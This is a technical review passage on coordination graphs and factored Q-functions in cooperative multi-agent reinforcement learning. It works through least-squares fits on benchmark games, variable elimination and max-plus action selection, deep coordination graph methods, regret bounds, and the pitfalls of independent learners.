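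In Dispersion, the payoff depends only on how many agents pick the second action. For counts from 0 to 6 it is 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the number of joint actions with each count is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1. The mean payoff over all joint actions is 2.0625 and the variance is 0.621. Swapping the names of the two actions doesn't change the payoff, so an agent's own action has no effect on the average payoff, and the three-agent effects vanish for the same reason. The average payoff is 1.875 when two given agents choose the same action and 2.25 when they choose different ones. Each pair effect is therefore ±0.1875, with a variance of 0.035, and the fifteen pairs together account for 0.527 of the total variance. The remaining 0.094 is the error of 0.09 that the pair and triple factorizations both reached.

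The number of pair effects covered also predicts the error for incomplete sets of components. Three separate pairs cover three of the fifteen pair effects, which leaves an error of 0.52. Two separate triples cover six pair effects, as do six overlapping pairs, and both sets leave an error of 0.41. The trained networks matched all three predictions to two decimal places.

Three separate pairs nevertheless lost no reward in any run. Each pair learns to split, so the whole team divides evenly. Two separate triples lost 0.6 on average despite their smaller error. A triple can only split two against one, and no term in the sum links the two triples, so about half the time both have the same majority action. The team then splits four against two and earns 2 instead of 3.

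Sparse Dispersion has the same pair effects as the ordinary game, ±0.1875, so the pairwise fits of the two games differ only by a constant. Castellini and colleagues observed that the learned values for the two versions look alike and suggested that the sparse rewards mislead the networks. The simpler explanation is that the only difference between these games that a pairwise sum can represent is the difference in their average payoffs.

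In Platonia, the best pairwise fit gives 5.6 to the joint action in which every agent idles and 3.0 to each of the six optima. It rates all-idle highest, although the true payoff there is 0, because idling is better than sending on average and two idle agents are better still. Adding triples doesn't change the fit because the three-agent effects are zero. With components for all groups of four, the fit gives 3.9 to each optimum and 2.8 to all-idle, which is the right order. With groups of five, the values are 5.4 and 0.6. Castellini and colleagues say that only the factored networks with groups of five reconstruct this payoff. This is fair for the values but slightly understates how useful groups of four are for choosing actions.

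Aloha has a known local structure that is not pairwise. Whether an island's broadcast succeeds depends on all its neighbours at once, so a middle island's contribution involves four islands. Pairwise components leave out about 9% of the variance but still identify both optimal joint actions. They rank only 42 of the 64 joint actions correctly, while three-agent components rank all 64 correctly.

Firefighting is the opposite case. Each house involves at most two firefighters, so a sum of pairwise components represents the payoffs exactly. Even a sum with one component per agent is nearly right. A burning house between two firefighters pays 0 if neither attends, 2 if one does and 3 if both do. The second firefighter therefore adds 1 less than the first, and this shortfall is the only part that one component per agent can't represent. It gives a pair effect of ±¼, with a variance of 1/16. Houses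 burn half the time, so with six agents the five inner houses together contribute 5/32, or about 0.16, which is the published error for one component per agent. With nine agents there are eight inner houses, so the error should be 0.25, and it was.

The mixture rule has larger errors because it averages the pair components. After enough uniform samples, each component holds the average payoff for its two agents' actions. Each pair effect appears in only one of the fifteen components, so averaging divides it by 15. In Dispersion, the predictions run from about 1.9 to 2.1, while the true payoffs run from 0 to 3. The mixture over all pairs still ranked all 64 joint actions correctly, with an error of 0.55. In games where single-agent effects also matter, averaging divides those effects by only 3, because each agent is in five of the fifteen pairs, so they outweigh the pair effects. In Aloha,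 the mixture over all pairs found neither optimum and lost 6, the whole payoff.

### Why pairs solved the Climb Game and triples did not

The all-pairs sum was the only factored learner that found the 6 in the Climb Game. Castellini and colleagues take this as a sign that small components can be good enough, and suggest that larger ones improve the other joint actions at the expense of the best one. The least-squares fits support a less encouraging reading. Since the payoff depends only on how many agents play A, so does each fit:

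| Agents playing A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | 64 | 192 | 240 | 160 | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| Payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pairwise fit | 2.12 | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.32 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 3.23 |
| Pairwise fit if all-A paid 0 | 2.04 | 0.66 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 1.05 | 2.63 |
| Triple fit | 2.62 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.72 |

The pairwise fit assigns 3.23 to all-A and 2.12 to the safe joint actions, in which nobody plays A, so it correctly selects all-A. The jackpot has little to do with this, because it is only one of 729 joint actions. A pairwise sum is a quadratic function of the number of agents playing A. Here it has to be high at 0 and low from 1 to 3, where most of the joint actions are, and a parabola with that shape rises again as more agents play A.

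If the jackpot is replaced with 0, the fit still gives all-A a value of 2.63, against 2.04 for the safe choices, so a team acting on it would pick all-A and get 0 when it could have had 3. The team succeeds in the original game because the fit's extrapolation happens to give the highest value to the action that pays the jackpot.

A sum of triples is a cubic in the same number, with enough freedom to stay near zero from 1 to 5, but it extrapolates in the opposite direction and gives all-A a value of −0.72. The trained triples were further off, with a squared error of 70.77 on all-A, which implies a learned value of about −2.4. A triple fit to the version without the jackpot would give −2.63, so the network had probably learned very little from the roughly 137 plays in which all-A paid 6.

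In the Penalty Game, extrapolation instead hurts the pairwise fit. The fit with one component per agent gives its highest value to all-B, which pays 3. The pairwise fit gives all-B a value of −4.6, because B is good mainly when teammates are mixing A and C, and each additional agent on B adds less. Its highest-valued joint action has three agents on B and three on A, which pays 0. The fit with three-agent components again gives its highest value to all-B. No sum of components for up to three agents earns close to the maximum payoff of 6.

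Pairs also beat triples in the nine-island version of Aloha. The trained pairs found the single optimal joint action, while the triples lost 2 in payoff, even though the pairs had the larger error (2.25 against 1.32).

### Larger teams and the joint learner

For larger teams, the joint learner falls behind. The last column gives the error of a network that outputs 0 for every combination, which is roughly the error at the start of training.

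| Game | Agents | Combinations | One-agent sum | All pairs | All triples | Joint learner | Output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 9 | 512 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 11.4 |
| Dispersion | 12 | 4,096 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 19.48 | 22.8 |
| Firefighting | 9 | 524,288 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.98 | 73.7 |
| Aloha | 9 | 512 | 6.14 | 2.25 | 1.32 | 4.86 | 18.2 |
| Aloha | 12 | 4,096 | 7.30 | 2.18 | 0.81 | 23.98 | 27.1 |

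A joint learner can represent all of these payoffs exactly, so its errors arise because it had not finished learning them when training ended. In twelve-agent Dispersion and nine-agent firefighting, its estimates had barely changed from their initial values. For one pattern of fires in the firefighting game, they lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, while the true payoffs are around 10.

In nine-agent firefighting, much of this comes from a shortage of data. A run of 100,000 uniform samples covers only about 17% of the 524,288 combinations, and a joint learner has no built-in way to estimate the rest correctly. A pair component has at most 64 entries, so the same run visits each of them many hundreds of times. This is the strongest case for factoring in these experiments, because the pair components are small and their sum represents the payoff exactly.

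The payoffs in twelve-agent Dispersion have no noise, so playing a joint action once is enough to know its value. A lookup table of rewards would be complete after about 36,000 random plays. The joint network trained on 100,000 plays, an average of 24 for each joint action, and still had an error of 19.48 because its learning rate of 0.00001 was too small to make full use of the data. Castellini and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and hidden layer to keep the comparison fair, but a setting that suits a network with four outputs can fail badly for one with 4,096. The gap between 19.48 and 0.17 is therefore specific to this joint network and these settings, and it overstates how much data a joint learner needs.

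The six-agent Climb Game shows a milder case of the same problem. The joint learner lost 2.7 on average. A run that misses the best joint action loses 3, so this average is consistent with one run in ten finding it.

Large components begin to have the joint learner's problem. In the Penalty Game, the ideal fit with all groups of five gives 4.9 to each optimum and 3.2 to all-B, so maximizing it would select an optimum. But the trained networks gave the optima only small positive values and valued all-B more highly. Each of these components has 243 outputs, a third as many as the joint learner.

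The training curves in Castellini and colleagues are consistent with this. Factored learners level off after a fraction of the samples, the mixture rule is slower than the shared loss, and the joint learner's disadvantage grows with the number of agents. With 20 agents, Dispersion has over a million joint actions, so most are never sampled. The length of training is unclear, because the stated budget is 100,000 samples for every game, but the curve for six-agent firefighting in Castellini's thesis runs to 700,000. If the nine-agent game also had the longer budget, the joint learner would still have seen each combination only about 1.3 times on average.

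### Supplying the true structure

Firefighting and Aloha have a true coordination graph, and the researchers also trained networks that used it. This made no visible difference for firefighting, where components for all pairs were already exact, but it made a large difference for Aloha. There, components that each cover an island and its neighbours had an error of 0.00 and ranked every joint action correctly with six, nine and twelve islands. With twelve islands, these components need 192 entries in total, compared with 4,096 for the joint table. Components for all triples need 1,760 entries, and they had an error of 0.81 and lost 2.

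The true structure helps little if the training rule is wrong. With six islands, the true structure trained under the mixture rule had an error of 3.20 and earned a third less than the best payoff.

A designer who does not know the true structure can use random overlapping groups instead. Castellini and colleagues report excellent performance from these groups on both games, but their results support this only for firefighting, where six random pairs found 747 of the 779 optimal combinations. In six-island Aloha, six random pairs found neither of the two optima and lost 4.4 out of 6, and with twelve islands, twelve random triples lost 7.6 out of 12. The difference again follows from the interaction orders. Firefighting has only five pair effects, all tiny, so missing some of them has little effect on the result. In Aloha, 13 of the 15 pairs have an effect, and many of these effects are large.

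### One-shot play and uniform sampling

These tests all use games with a single move, where an error can't spread from one state to another. Castellini and colleagues argue that any limit they find should carry over to longer tasks, because a value-based team faces a one-shot choice in every state. That seems right for limits of representation. They also say that good results in one-shot games don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

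Uniform sampling is the larger restriction. Real learners more often play joint actions that look good, and the best fit depends on which joint actions they play. The researchers tested this once, on six-agent Dispersion, by having each method choose a joint action with probability proportional to e^Q̂(a), a Boltzmann policy with temperature 1. The results were much the same as under uniform sampling, and they conclude that a method that does badly under uniform sampling is unlikely to do better under a changing policy.

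The test is mild for such a strong conclusion. If the learned values were correct, this policy would play an even split 61% of the time instead of 31%, and each unanimous joint action would still come up about 150 times in 100,000 plays. The conclusion also fails in at least one of the games Castellini and colleagues test. Suppose a Platonia team nearly always has agent 1 send and the others stay idle, and occasionally one agent changes its action. Each such change lowers the payoff from 6 to 0, and a sum with one component per agent can fit all seven of these joint actions exactly. The sum then gives the highest value to an optimum, whereas under uniform sampling it gives the highest value to nobody sending. Castellini and colleagues hint at this when they remark that an agent that once sends the telegram successfully will keep sending it. However, this requires the team to be playing near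 an optimum already.

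## Choosing the joint action when components overlap

A team that has learned a factored Q-function still has to find the joint action with the highest sum of components. In the six-agent games, a computer can list every joint action, but twenty agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions.

With one component per agent, each agent can maximise its own component separately, and together their choices maximise the sum. This fails when two components share an agent, because one component may be largest when that agent plays A and the other when it plays B. The team then has to maximise the whole sum jointly. In a task with many steps, it must do this every time it acts and in every training update, since the learning target contains the highest value of the next state.

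### Variable elimination on a chain of four agents

Suppose four agents each choose 0 or 1, and three pairwise components link agents 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The first action in each row belongs to the lower-numbered agent.

| Actions of the pair | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | f₃₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The largest entries are 4, 5 and 6, but no joint action reaches their sum of 15, because agent 2 would have to play 0 to get the 4 and 1 to get the 5.

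Variable elimination, which Guestrin, Koller and Parr applied to coordination graphs in 2001, removes the agents one at a time. Before removing an agent, the algorithm finds that agent's best action for each combination of its neighbours' actions and records the resulting values in a new table.

1. Agent 1 appears only in f₁₂. If agent 2 plays 0, agent 1's best reply is 0, worth 4. If agent 2 plays 1, the best reply is 1, worth 3. The new table for agent 2 is φ₂ = (4, 3).
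2. If agent 3 plays 0, agent 2 can get 4 + 1 by playing 0 or 3 + 0 by playing 1, so it plays 0 for 5. If agent 3 plays 1, the options are 4 + 2 and 3 + 5, so agent 2 plays 1 for 8. The new table is φ₃ = (5, 8).
3. If agent 4 plays 0, agent 3 compares 5 + 6 with 8 + 1 and plays 0 for 11. If agent 4 plays 1, it compares 5 + 0 with 8 + 2 and plays 1 for 10. The new table is φ₄ = (11, 10).
4. Agent 4 plays 0.

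A second sweep runs backwards through the stored replies. Agent 3's reply to 0 is 0, agent 2's reply to that is 0, and agent 1's reply to that is also 0. The team earns 4 + 1 + 6 = 11, the highest payoff in the game. After step 2, agent 3 seemed better off playing 1, which gave 8, than playing 0, which gave 5. Committing to 1 then would have led to a payoff of 10, which is why the algorithm keeps a reply for each case.

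The first sweep takes 15 operations: 8 additions and 7 comparisons. Checking all 16 joint actions takes 47, with two additions for each action and 15 comparisons. Each further agent on the chain adds six operations to the sweep but doubles the number of joint actions, so with 20 agents the sweep takes 111 operations and checking every joint action takes about 20 million.

The order of elimination affects the amount of computation but not the answer. If agent 2 is eliminated first, its best reply depends on both agent 1 and agent 3, which previously shared no component. The new table has an entry for each of their four action combinations, and the total rises to 21 operations. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, recommend starting with the agent that has the fewest neighbours.

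### Induced width

The most neighbours that any agent still has when its turn comes, under the best order, is the graph's induced width, w. An agent with w neighbours and m actions has to consider m^(w+1) combinations. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) gives the run time as the number of agents times m to the power of the width, where the width also counts the agent being removed. For 20 agents with three actions:

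| Graph | Entries stored | Induced width | Combinations examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 171 | 1 | 174 |
| Ring | 180 | 2 | 498 |
| 4-by-5 grid | 279 | 4 | at most 4,860 |
| All pairs | 1,710 | 19 | 5.2 billion |

Every tree has induced width one and needs only two sweeps. A sum over all pairs needs very little storage but is no easier to maximise than a joint table, because removing even the first agent means going through all 3.5 billion joint actions. The complete sets of pairs that fitted the six-agent games so well therefore take few resources to store and learn, but choosing a joint action with them takes a lot of computation for large teams.

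Probably no algorithm can find the best joint action efficiently in every case. Suppose each agent has two actions, and each edge of a graph contributes 1 to the total if its two agents choose differently and 0 otherwise. The best joint action then splits the agents into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Finding the best elimination order is also NP-hard, and *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) notes that some graphs have no order with a low width.

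### Max-plus message passing

Max-plus, also called max-sum, avoids the growing tables by never creating new dependencies. Agent i repeatedly sends its neighbour j one number for each of j's actions:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ f_i(a_i) + f_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ_k μ_ki(a_i) ] + c_ij

Here f_i is agent i's own component, if it has one, the sum runs over i's neighbours other than j, and c_ij is a constant that keeps the message values from growing. Each agent then sums its own component and all its incoming messages and picks the action with the highest total.

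On the chain, with c_ij set to zero, six messages of two numbers each are enough to find the best joint action. The three messages towards agent 4 are the tables from variable elimination: (4, 3), (5, 8) and (11, 10). In the other direction, agent 4 sends (6, 2), agent 3 sends (7, 7) and agent 2 sends (11, 10). Agent 2 adds the (4, 3) from agent 1 to the (7, 7) from agent 3 and gets (11, 10), and every other agent gets the same totals. The first total is the best payoff the team can reach if that agent plays 0, and the second is the best if it plays 1, so all four agents can safely choose 0 on their own.

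Max-plus is exact on trees if the agents break ties by announcing their choices in turn. On a graph with a cycle, an agent's message comes back to it, and the same payoff is counted more than once. The messages may never converge, and the resulting joint action is not guaranteed to be optimal. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from every message to stop the values from growing. Their "anytime" version also computes the payoff of the current joint action from time to time and keeps the best joint action found so far.

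In a comparison on random graphs of 15 agents, with five actions each and an average of five neighbours, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds per decision and max-plus about 10 milliseconds. With ten actions, variable elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs whose agents averaged more than four neighbours. On sparse graphs, below about 2.5 neighbours on average, variable elimination was faster than max-plus as well as exact. Plain max-plus did worse as the graphs became denser and often swung between good and bad joint actions, but the anytime version came close to the optimum on all the test sets. The payoffs in these tests were random numbers, and a learned Q-function may be harder or easier to maximise.

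Max-plus also works for components that cover more than two agents. Kok and Vlassis add an artificial agent whose actions are the group's joint actions, and connect it to each member by a pair component that makes the member's action match the joint action. For three agents with three actions each, the artificial agent has 27 actions. This is consistent with the proof that pairs cannot represent three-agent parity, because the artificial agent holds the whole three-agent table.

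A central controller can run the algorithm at each decision if it has all the components. Otherwise the agents have to exchange messages before every move. If every pair of 20 agents shares a component, one pass takes 380 messages, and a cyclic graph usually needs several passes. In the distributed anytime version, the agents also have to add up their payoffs along a tree that connects them all and send the total back.

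An imperfect search also affects training. If max-plus misses the maximum of the sum, it returns a joint action with a lower value, so the learning target is too low and the error passes into the values of earlier states.

### Deep Coordination Graphs

Kok and Vlassis stored their components as tables, which limited them to small problems. In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2020), Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson replaced the tables with neural networks. A recurrent network summarises what each agent has seen and done. One shared network turns each agent's summary into a utility, and another turns two agents' summaries into a payoff for each pair of their actions. All pairs use the same network, so one pair's experience also trains the others. Each payoff is the average of two outputs, one for each order of the agents, so the order doesn't affect the result. The method runs a few passes of max-plus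 and uses the best joint action found both to act and to compute the learning target.

The number of steps in k passes is proportional to k·m·(n + m) times the number of edges. With n = 8 agents, m = 6 actions and all 28 pairs, that is about 2,350 steps per pass, compared with 1.7 million joint actions. However, maximisation over all pairs is only approximate.

The pair tables can themselves become large. In the combat game StarCraft II, an agent facing eight enemies has 13 actions, so a pair has 169 payoffs, and each play updates only one of them. The researchers therefore also tried a low-rank version, which writes the table as a sum of K products:

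f(a_i, a_j) = Σ_k u_k(a_i) · v_k(a_j)

With K = 1, the network needs 26 outputs instead of 169 and can still represent some payoffs exactly. In the 3-by-3 game, the pair effect is a single product, 14.22 · u(a) · u(b), with u = 1 for A and −½ for B and C. Adding it to the additive fit reproduces the payoff table exactly. The same holds for any two-agent payoff that depends only on whether each agent plays one particular action.

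Their main test was a hunt in which eight agents chase eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. Two adjacent agents that try to catch a prey at the same time earn a reward of 10, and then they and the prey leave the grid. An agent that tries alone incurs a penalty for the team. Without a penalty, VDN, which sums one component per agent, did as well as the fully connected pair graph. VDN became unreliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely from a penalty of 1.5. At a penalty of 2, VDN, independent learners and QMIX (which combines one utility per agent more flexibly) ended with a return of 0, while every run with the fully connected graph solved the task. The failures are cases of relative overgeneralisation, in which trying to catch a prey looks worse on average than not trying while partners still act more or less at random.

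QTRAN, which learns a value for whole joint actions, also solved the task but needed more samples. Pair components without shared networks learned very slowly, so the result depended heavily on sharing networks as well as on using pairs.

Sparser graphs were unreliable. With the agents linked in a line, a ring or a star, which covers only seven or eight of the 28 pairs, some runs came close to the optimum and others scored 0. The researchers suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches happened to be made by agents that shared no component, after which the team stopped attempting catches.

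This describes the methods of 2020, and later training methods have solved versions of the hunt with one utility per agent. In the same paper, the pair payoffs made little difference on most of the six StarCraft II maps.

In a second version of the hunt, a single agent could catch prey, but a coin toss at every step decided whether a catch gave a reward of 1 or −1. Agents could see the result of the toss only near one corner of the grid. The fully connected graph came close to the best possible return, because one agent could watch the corner while its pair payoffs influenced everyone else's choice. Methods with independent execution had to herd the prey towards the corner. The gain in this task came largely from the communication that max-plus already requires.

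### Learned graphs and richer sums

If using all pairs takes too much computation and a badly chosen sparse graph is unreliable, one option is to learn which edges matter. The context-aware sparse graphs of Wang, Zeng and colleagues keep only the edges whose payoffs vary most. This reduces the computation for each decision but may drop an interaction that the task needs. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna, 2026) lists several other designs, including one whose graphs allow a search in polynomial time.

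In much of the recent work, the edges of a "coordination graph" instead carry information about what the agents observe, and a graph neural network mixes this information before any values are computed. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) starts from several complete graphs, learns how to weight and combine them, and uses the result to enrich each agent's summary. The values still come from all pairs, as in the 2020 method. The paper reports better results and faster learning than earlier graph methods. Since the sum still has no components above pairs and maximising it takes the same amount of computation, any gain has to come from better inputs to the components.

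*Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the original idea. It sorts agents into groups, penalises links between groups more heavily than links within them, and compresses the messages. Each agent then ranks its own actions by a utility, so no joint maximisation is needed, and the method runs with up to 100 agents. The reported extra running time is 3.8%. This nearly reverses the 2020 trade-off, since agents are better informed and choosing actions takes little computation, but no component depends on two agents' actions. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna get the graph from a language model, which takes a short description of each agent's observation and returns a matrix of weights. Their method also only mixes observations, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough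 in their tests.

Kang and colleagues instead combine pair payoffs non-linearly. The combination fits games that no pairwise sum can fit, but max-plus can't maximise it directly. Their network is piecewise linear, and they constrain its weights so that its output is always the largest of a set of weighted sums of the pair payoffs. Running max-plus once for each sum and taking the best result would therefore give the maximum, but with m hidden units there can be 2^m sums. Their faster method visits only a few of them and guarantees a local optimum. Both guarantees assume that max-plus solves each sum exactly, which it may not do on the complete graphs that they use.

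### Choosing in order

The agents can also avoid the search by acting one after another. In *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, each agent sees the actions of certain earlier agents before choosing its own.

The four-agent chain shows why this helps. When all four agents play 1, the payoff is 10. If one of them switches to 0, the payoff drops to 7, 5, 3 or 9, depending on which agent switches. A team that improves one agent's action at a time will stay there, even though all zeros pays 11. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action, agent 3 sees agent 2's and agent 4 sees agent 3's, each can learn a reply to each possible action. Then when agent 1 switches to 0, the others follow and the payoff rises to 11, so agent 1 has a reason to switch.

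The paper proves that the joint policy is globally optimal if two conditions hold. Each agent must see the action of every earlier agent that shares a component with it or with any later agent, and its reply to each combination of actions it might see must be the best one, given how the others choose. On a chain, seeing the previous agent's action satisfies the first condition. If the middle agent of a three-agent line instead goes last and sees both ends, the team can still get stuck, because the two ends choose without seeing each other.

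Variable elimination stores these same replies, in reverse order. In a ring, each agent has to see the choices of at most two others, but with components for all pairs, each agent has to see the choices of everyone before it. The exponential complexity is now in the policies that the agents learn rather than in the computation when they act, and finding the best order is as hard as before. When they act, the agents need only pass on their choices, though the last one has to wait for the others. The theorem also assumes that all agents see the full state and that the coordination graph is exact for the value function.

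Gupta and colleagues avoid the waiting in *Action-Graph Policies* by letting all agents act at once. First, a network compares all the agents' available actions with one another and gives each agent a summary. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the total number of actions across all agents. This is far smaller than the number of joint actions, but the method has no comparable guarantee of finding the best one.

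### Constraints

Some teams also have to respect limits, such as avoiding collisions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) trains two values for each pair of agents, one for the task and one for the constraint. When the agents act, they multiply the second value by a weight λ and add it to the first, and max-sum finds a joint action for the combined values. Changing λ makes the team more or less cautious without retraining. In tests where 3 to 10 agents had to spread out over target positions without colliding, this model offered better trade-offs between the task and the constraint than methods trained separately for each level of caution.

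Training takes little computation because each pair computes its learning target from its own best next actions, without checking whether they match the choices of other pairs. On the four-agent chain, the separate maxima add up to 15, but the team can earn at most 11. These targets are too high whenever the pairs choose different actions for a shared agent. The paper's error bound accounts for coordination errors, and max-sum still reconciles the pairs' choices when the team acts.

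### Regret bounds

The data savings from small components can be expressed formally as a bound on regret in bandit problems. In these problems, a team plays the same one-shot game repeatedly with noisy rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not playing the best joint action from the start. *Learning to Coordinate with Coordination Graphs in Repeated Single-Stage Multi-Agent Decision Problems* (Bargiacchi, Verstraeten et al., 2018) gives an algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of plays and only linearly with the number of agents.

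Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse Hypergraphs*, bound the regret over T plays for the worst case. Their algorithm estimates a value for every local entry and plays the joint action with the highest sum. The estimate is the entry's average reward so far or, with probability ε, a random draw from around that average. Apart from logarithms, its regret is at most of the order of

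√((C/ε)^ρ · L · T)

where L is the number of local entries, ρ the number of components and C a constant. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than about √(L·T)/ρ. What matters is therefore the number of local entries and not the number of joint actions. For six agents in three fixed pairs, L is 27, while a learner that treats every joint action separately faces 729. The square root is about five times smaller. For all 15 pairs, L is still only 135, but the factor (C/ε)^15 can easily cancel the gain.

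Both results assume that the payoff is a sum over the given components. The averages in Jin and colleagues' algorithm also require a separate reward from each group, so a team that receives a single number has to work out each group's share. Jin and colleagues state that variable elimination finds the best joint action in time proportional to L. This holds for a tree of pairs, but it can't hold for every graph, because maximum cut would then be easy to solve.

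## Whether factoring removes non-stationarity

Factoring a Q-function eases non-stationarity, the drift in an agent's learning target caused by its teammates' changing behaviour, but does not always remove it. Where the components can represent the payoffs exactly, a factored learner's values do not depend on how the agents behave during training. Where they can't, the values shift with that behaviour, and a sum with one component per agent can lead the team to the same kinds of mistakes as independent learning. Castellini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a factored Q-function "does not introduce non-stationarity", but in the 2021 journal version they wrote, more accurately, that factoring "eases the non-stationarity problem".

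### The part of the target that moves

An independent learner has no record of what its teammates did, so its value for an action is an average over their behaviour. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this out for tasks with many steps. When every agent sees the state, and with the discount factor γ included, the value for agent i is

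Q_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) ]

where the first sum runs over the teammates' actions a_−i, and π_−i is the probability that they choose them. The reward r and the transition probabilities P belong to the environment and stay fixed. Only π_−i changes as the teammates learn, and it changes the value of every action that agent i has.

A joint learner records the whole joint action, so the reward and transition probabilities for each joint action don't depend on π_−i. Its target still changes during training because it contains the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, as in single-agent Q-learning. The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning allow for this, but not for the changing rewards and transitions that an independent learner faces.

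### The 3/8 threshold

In the 3-by-3 game, suppose agent 2 plays A with probability p. Agent 1 then earns an average of 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 if it plays A, and −12p if it plays B or C. The difference is 32p − 12, so A is better only if p is above 3/8. Agents that explore uniformly play A a third of the time, slightly below that threshold.

This is relative overgeneralisation. A is the best action when the partner matches it, but B and C are better on average over what the partner actually does, and an independent learner can estimate only that average.

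The trap also persists under ε-greedy exploration, which many learners use. An ε-greedy agent plays a random action with probability ε and its highest-valued action otherwise. If agent 2 currently values A most, it plays A with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which is above 3/8 for any ε below 15/16. If it values B or C most, it plays A with probability ε/3, which is never more than 1/3. So at ordinary exploration rates, A looks best to agent 1 in its data only if agent 2 already prefers A, and vice versa. Since training usually starts with nearly uniform exploration, both agents tend to learn to avoid A, and after that no value of ε will lead them back to it.

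The problem is worse in larger teams. In the six-agent Climb Game, the reward is 6 if every agent plays A and 3 if none does. If each teammate plays A with probability p, an agent's expected reward is 6p⁵ for playing A and 3(1 − p)⁵ for any other action, so A is better only if p exceeds about 0.47. Under uniform exploration, the expected reward is 0.02 for A and 0.40 for each of the other two actions.

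### Five ways for independent learners to fail

Non-stationarity is only one of the complaints against independent learners. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) lists local equilibria and poor credit assignment beside it. The most careful catalogue is older. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe five problems:

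- **Pareto-selection.** There are several best joint actions, and the agents may each pick their part of a different one. In a two-agent penalty game, the team gets 10 if both play a or both play c, but a penalty if one plays a and the other c.
- **Non-stationarity.** The teammates' policies change while the agent learns.
- **Stochasticity.** The rewards themselves are noisy, and an agent cannot tell this noise from a change in its teammates' behaviour.
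- **Alter-exploration.** A teammate's random exploration disturbs what the agent has learned. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1 that is 19% for two agents, 47% for six and 88% for twenty.
- **Shadowed equilibria.** An equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve on by changing its own action alone. It is shadowed if an agent that leaves it can end up with less than any agent could get by leaving some other joint action.

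The 3-by-3 game has a single best joint action and no noise, so neither Pareto-selection nor stochasticity plays a part. (A, A) isn't shadowed under the formal definition, because an agent gets −12 whether it leaves (A, A) or leaves (B, B) to play A. The definition uses worst-case payoffs, but independent learners compare average payoffs, so they can fail even in a game that formally has no shadowed equilibrium.

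How fast the agents stop exploring also matters. In the penalty game with a penalty of 100, plain independent Q-learning found a best joint action in 0% to 97% of trials, depending only on how quickly the researchers reduced exploration. With a slightly slower schedule than the best one, the success rate fell from 97% to 73%. In a version for larger teams with noisy rewards, the success rate was 98% with three agents and 6% with four.

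### Remedies for independent learners

Several remedies make the learner attribute low rewards to its partner's actions. The most extreme is distributed Q-learning, in which an agent raises its estimates after good rewards and never lowers them. In the 3-by-3 game, its value for A rises to 8 and its value for B to 0, so it picks A. Lauer and Riedmiller, who proposed the method in 2000, proved that it finds the best policy when nothing in the environment is random. But an agent that never lowers an estimate also mistakes a lucky reward for a typical one. In one test by Matignon and colleagues, a safe option gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, and the optimistic agents chose it over the better alternative in all 200 trials.

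Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses two learning rates, α for raising an estimate and a smaller β for lowering it. If agent 2 plays uniformly in the 3-by-3 game and both rates are small, agent 1's value for A settles where the increases from the occasional 8 balance the decreases from the more frequent −12. When β is a tenth of α, A settles at 4.67 and B and C at −0.57, so agent 1 prefers A. It prefers A whenever β is less than 4/7 of α.

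By the same calculation, β must be below about 1/229 of α in the six-agent Climb Game, because 242 of the 243 rewards for playing A are zero. A learner with such a ratio ignores low rewards almost completely, so noise misleads it nearly as badly as it misleads a fully optimistic learner.

Lenient learners start out optimistic, ignoring low rewards while their teammates act mostly at random, and give those rewards more weight the more often they have tried an action. Matignon and colleagues left these learners out of their tests because the parameters were too hard to tune. They did test their own recursive version of frequency maximum Q-value (FMQ), which sets each action's score between its average reward and its best reward, depending on how often the best reward occurs. The table gives the share of trials in which the agents found a best joint action. In the two-agent climbing game, the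 best joint action pays 11, the next best equilibrium pays 7, and mixing actions from the two pays −30.

| | Penalty game, penalty 100 | Climbing game | Climbing, partly random rewards | Climbing, fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

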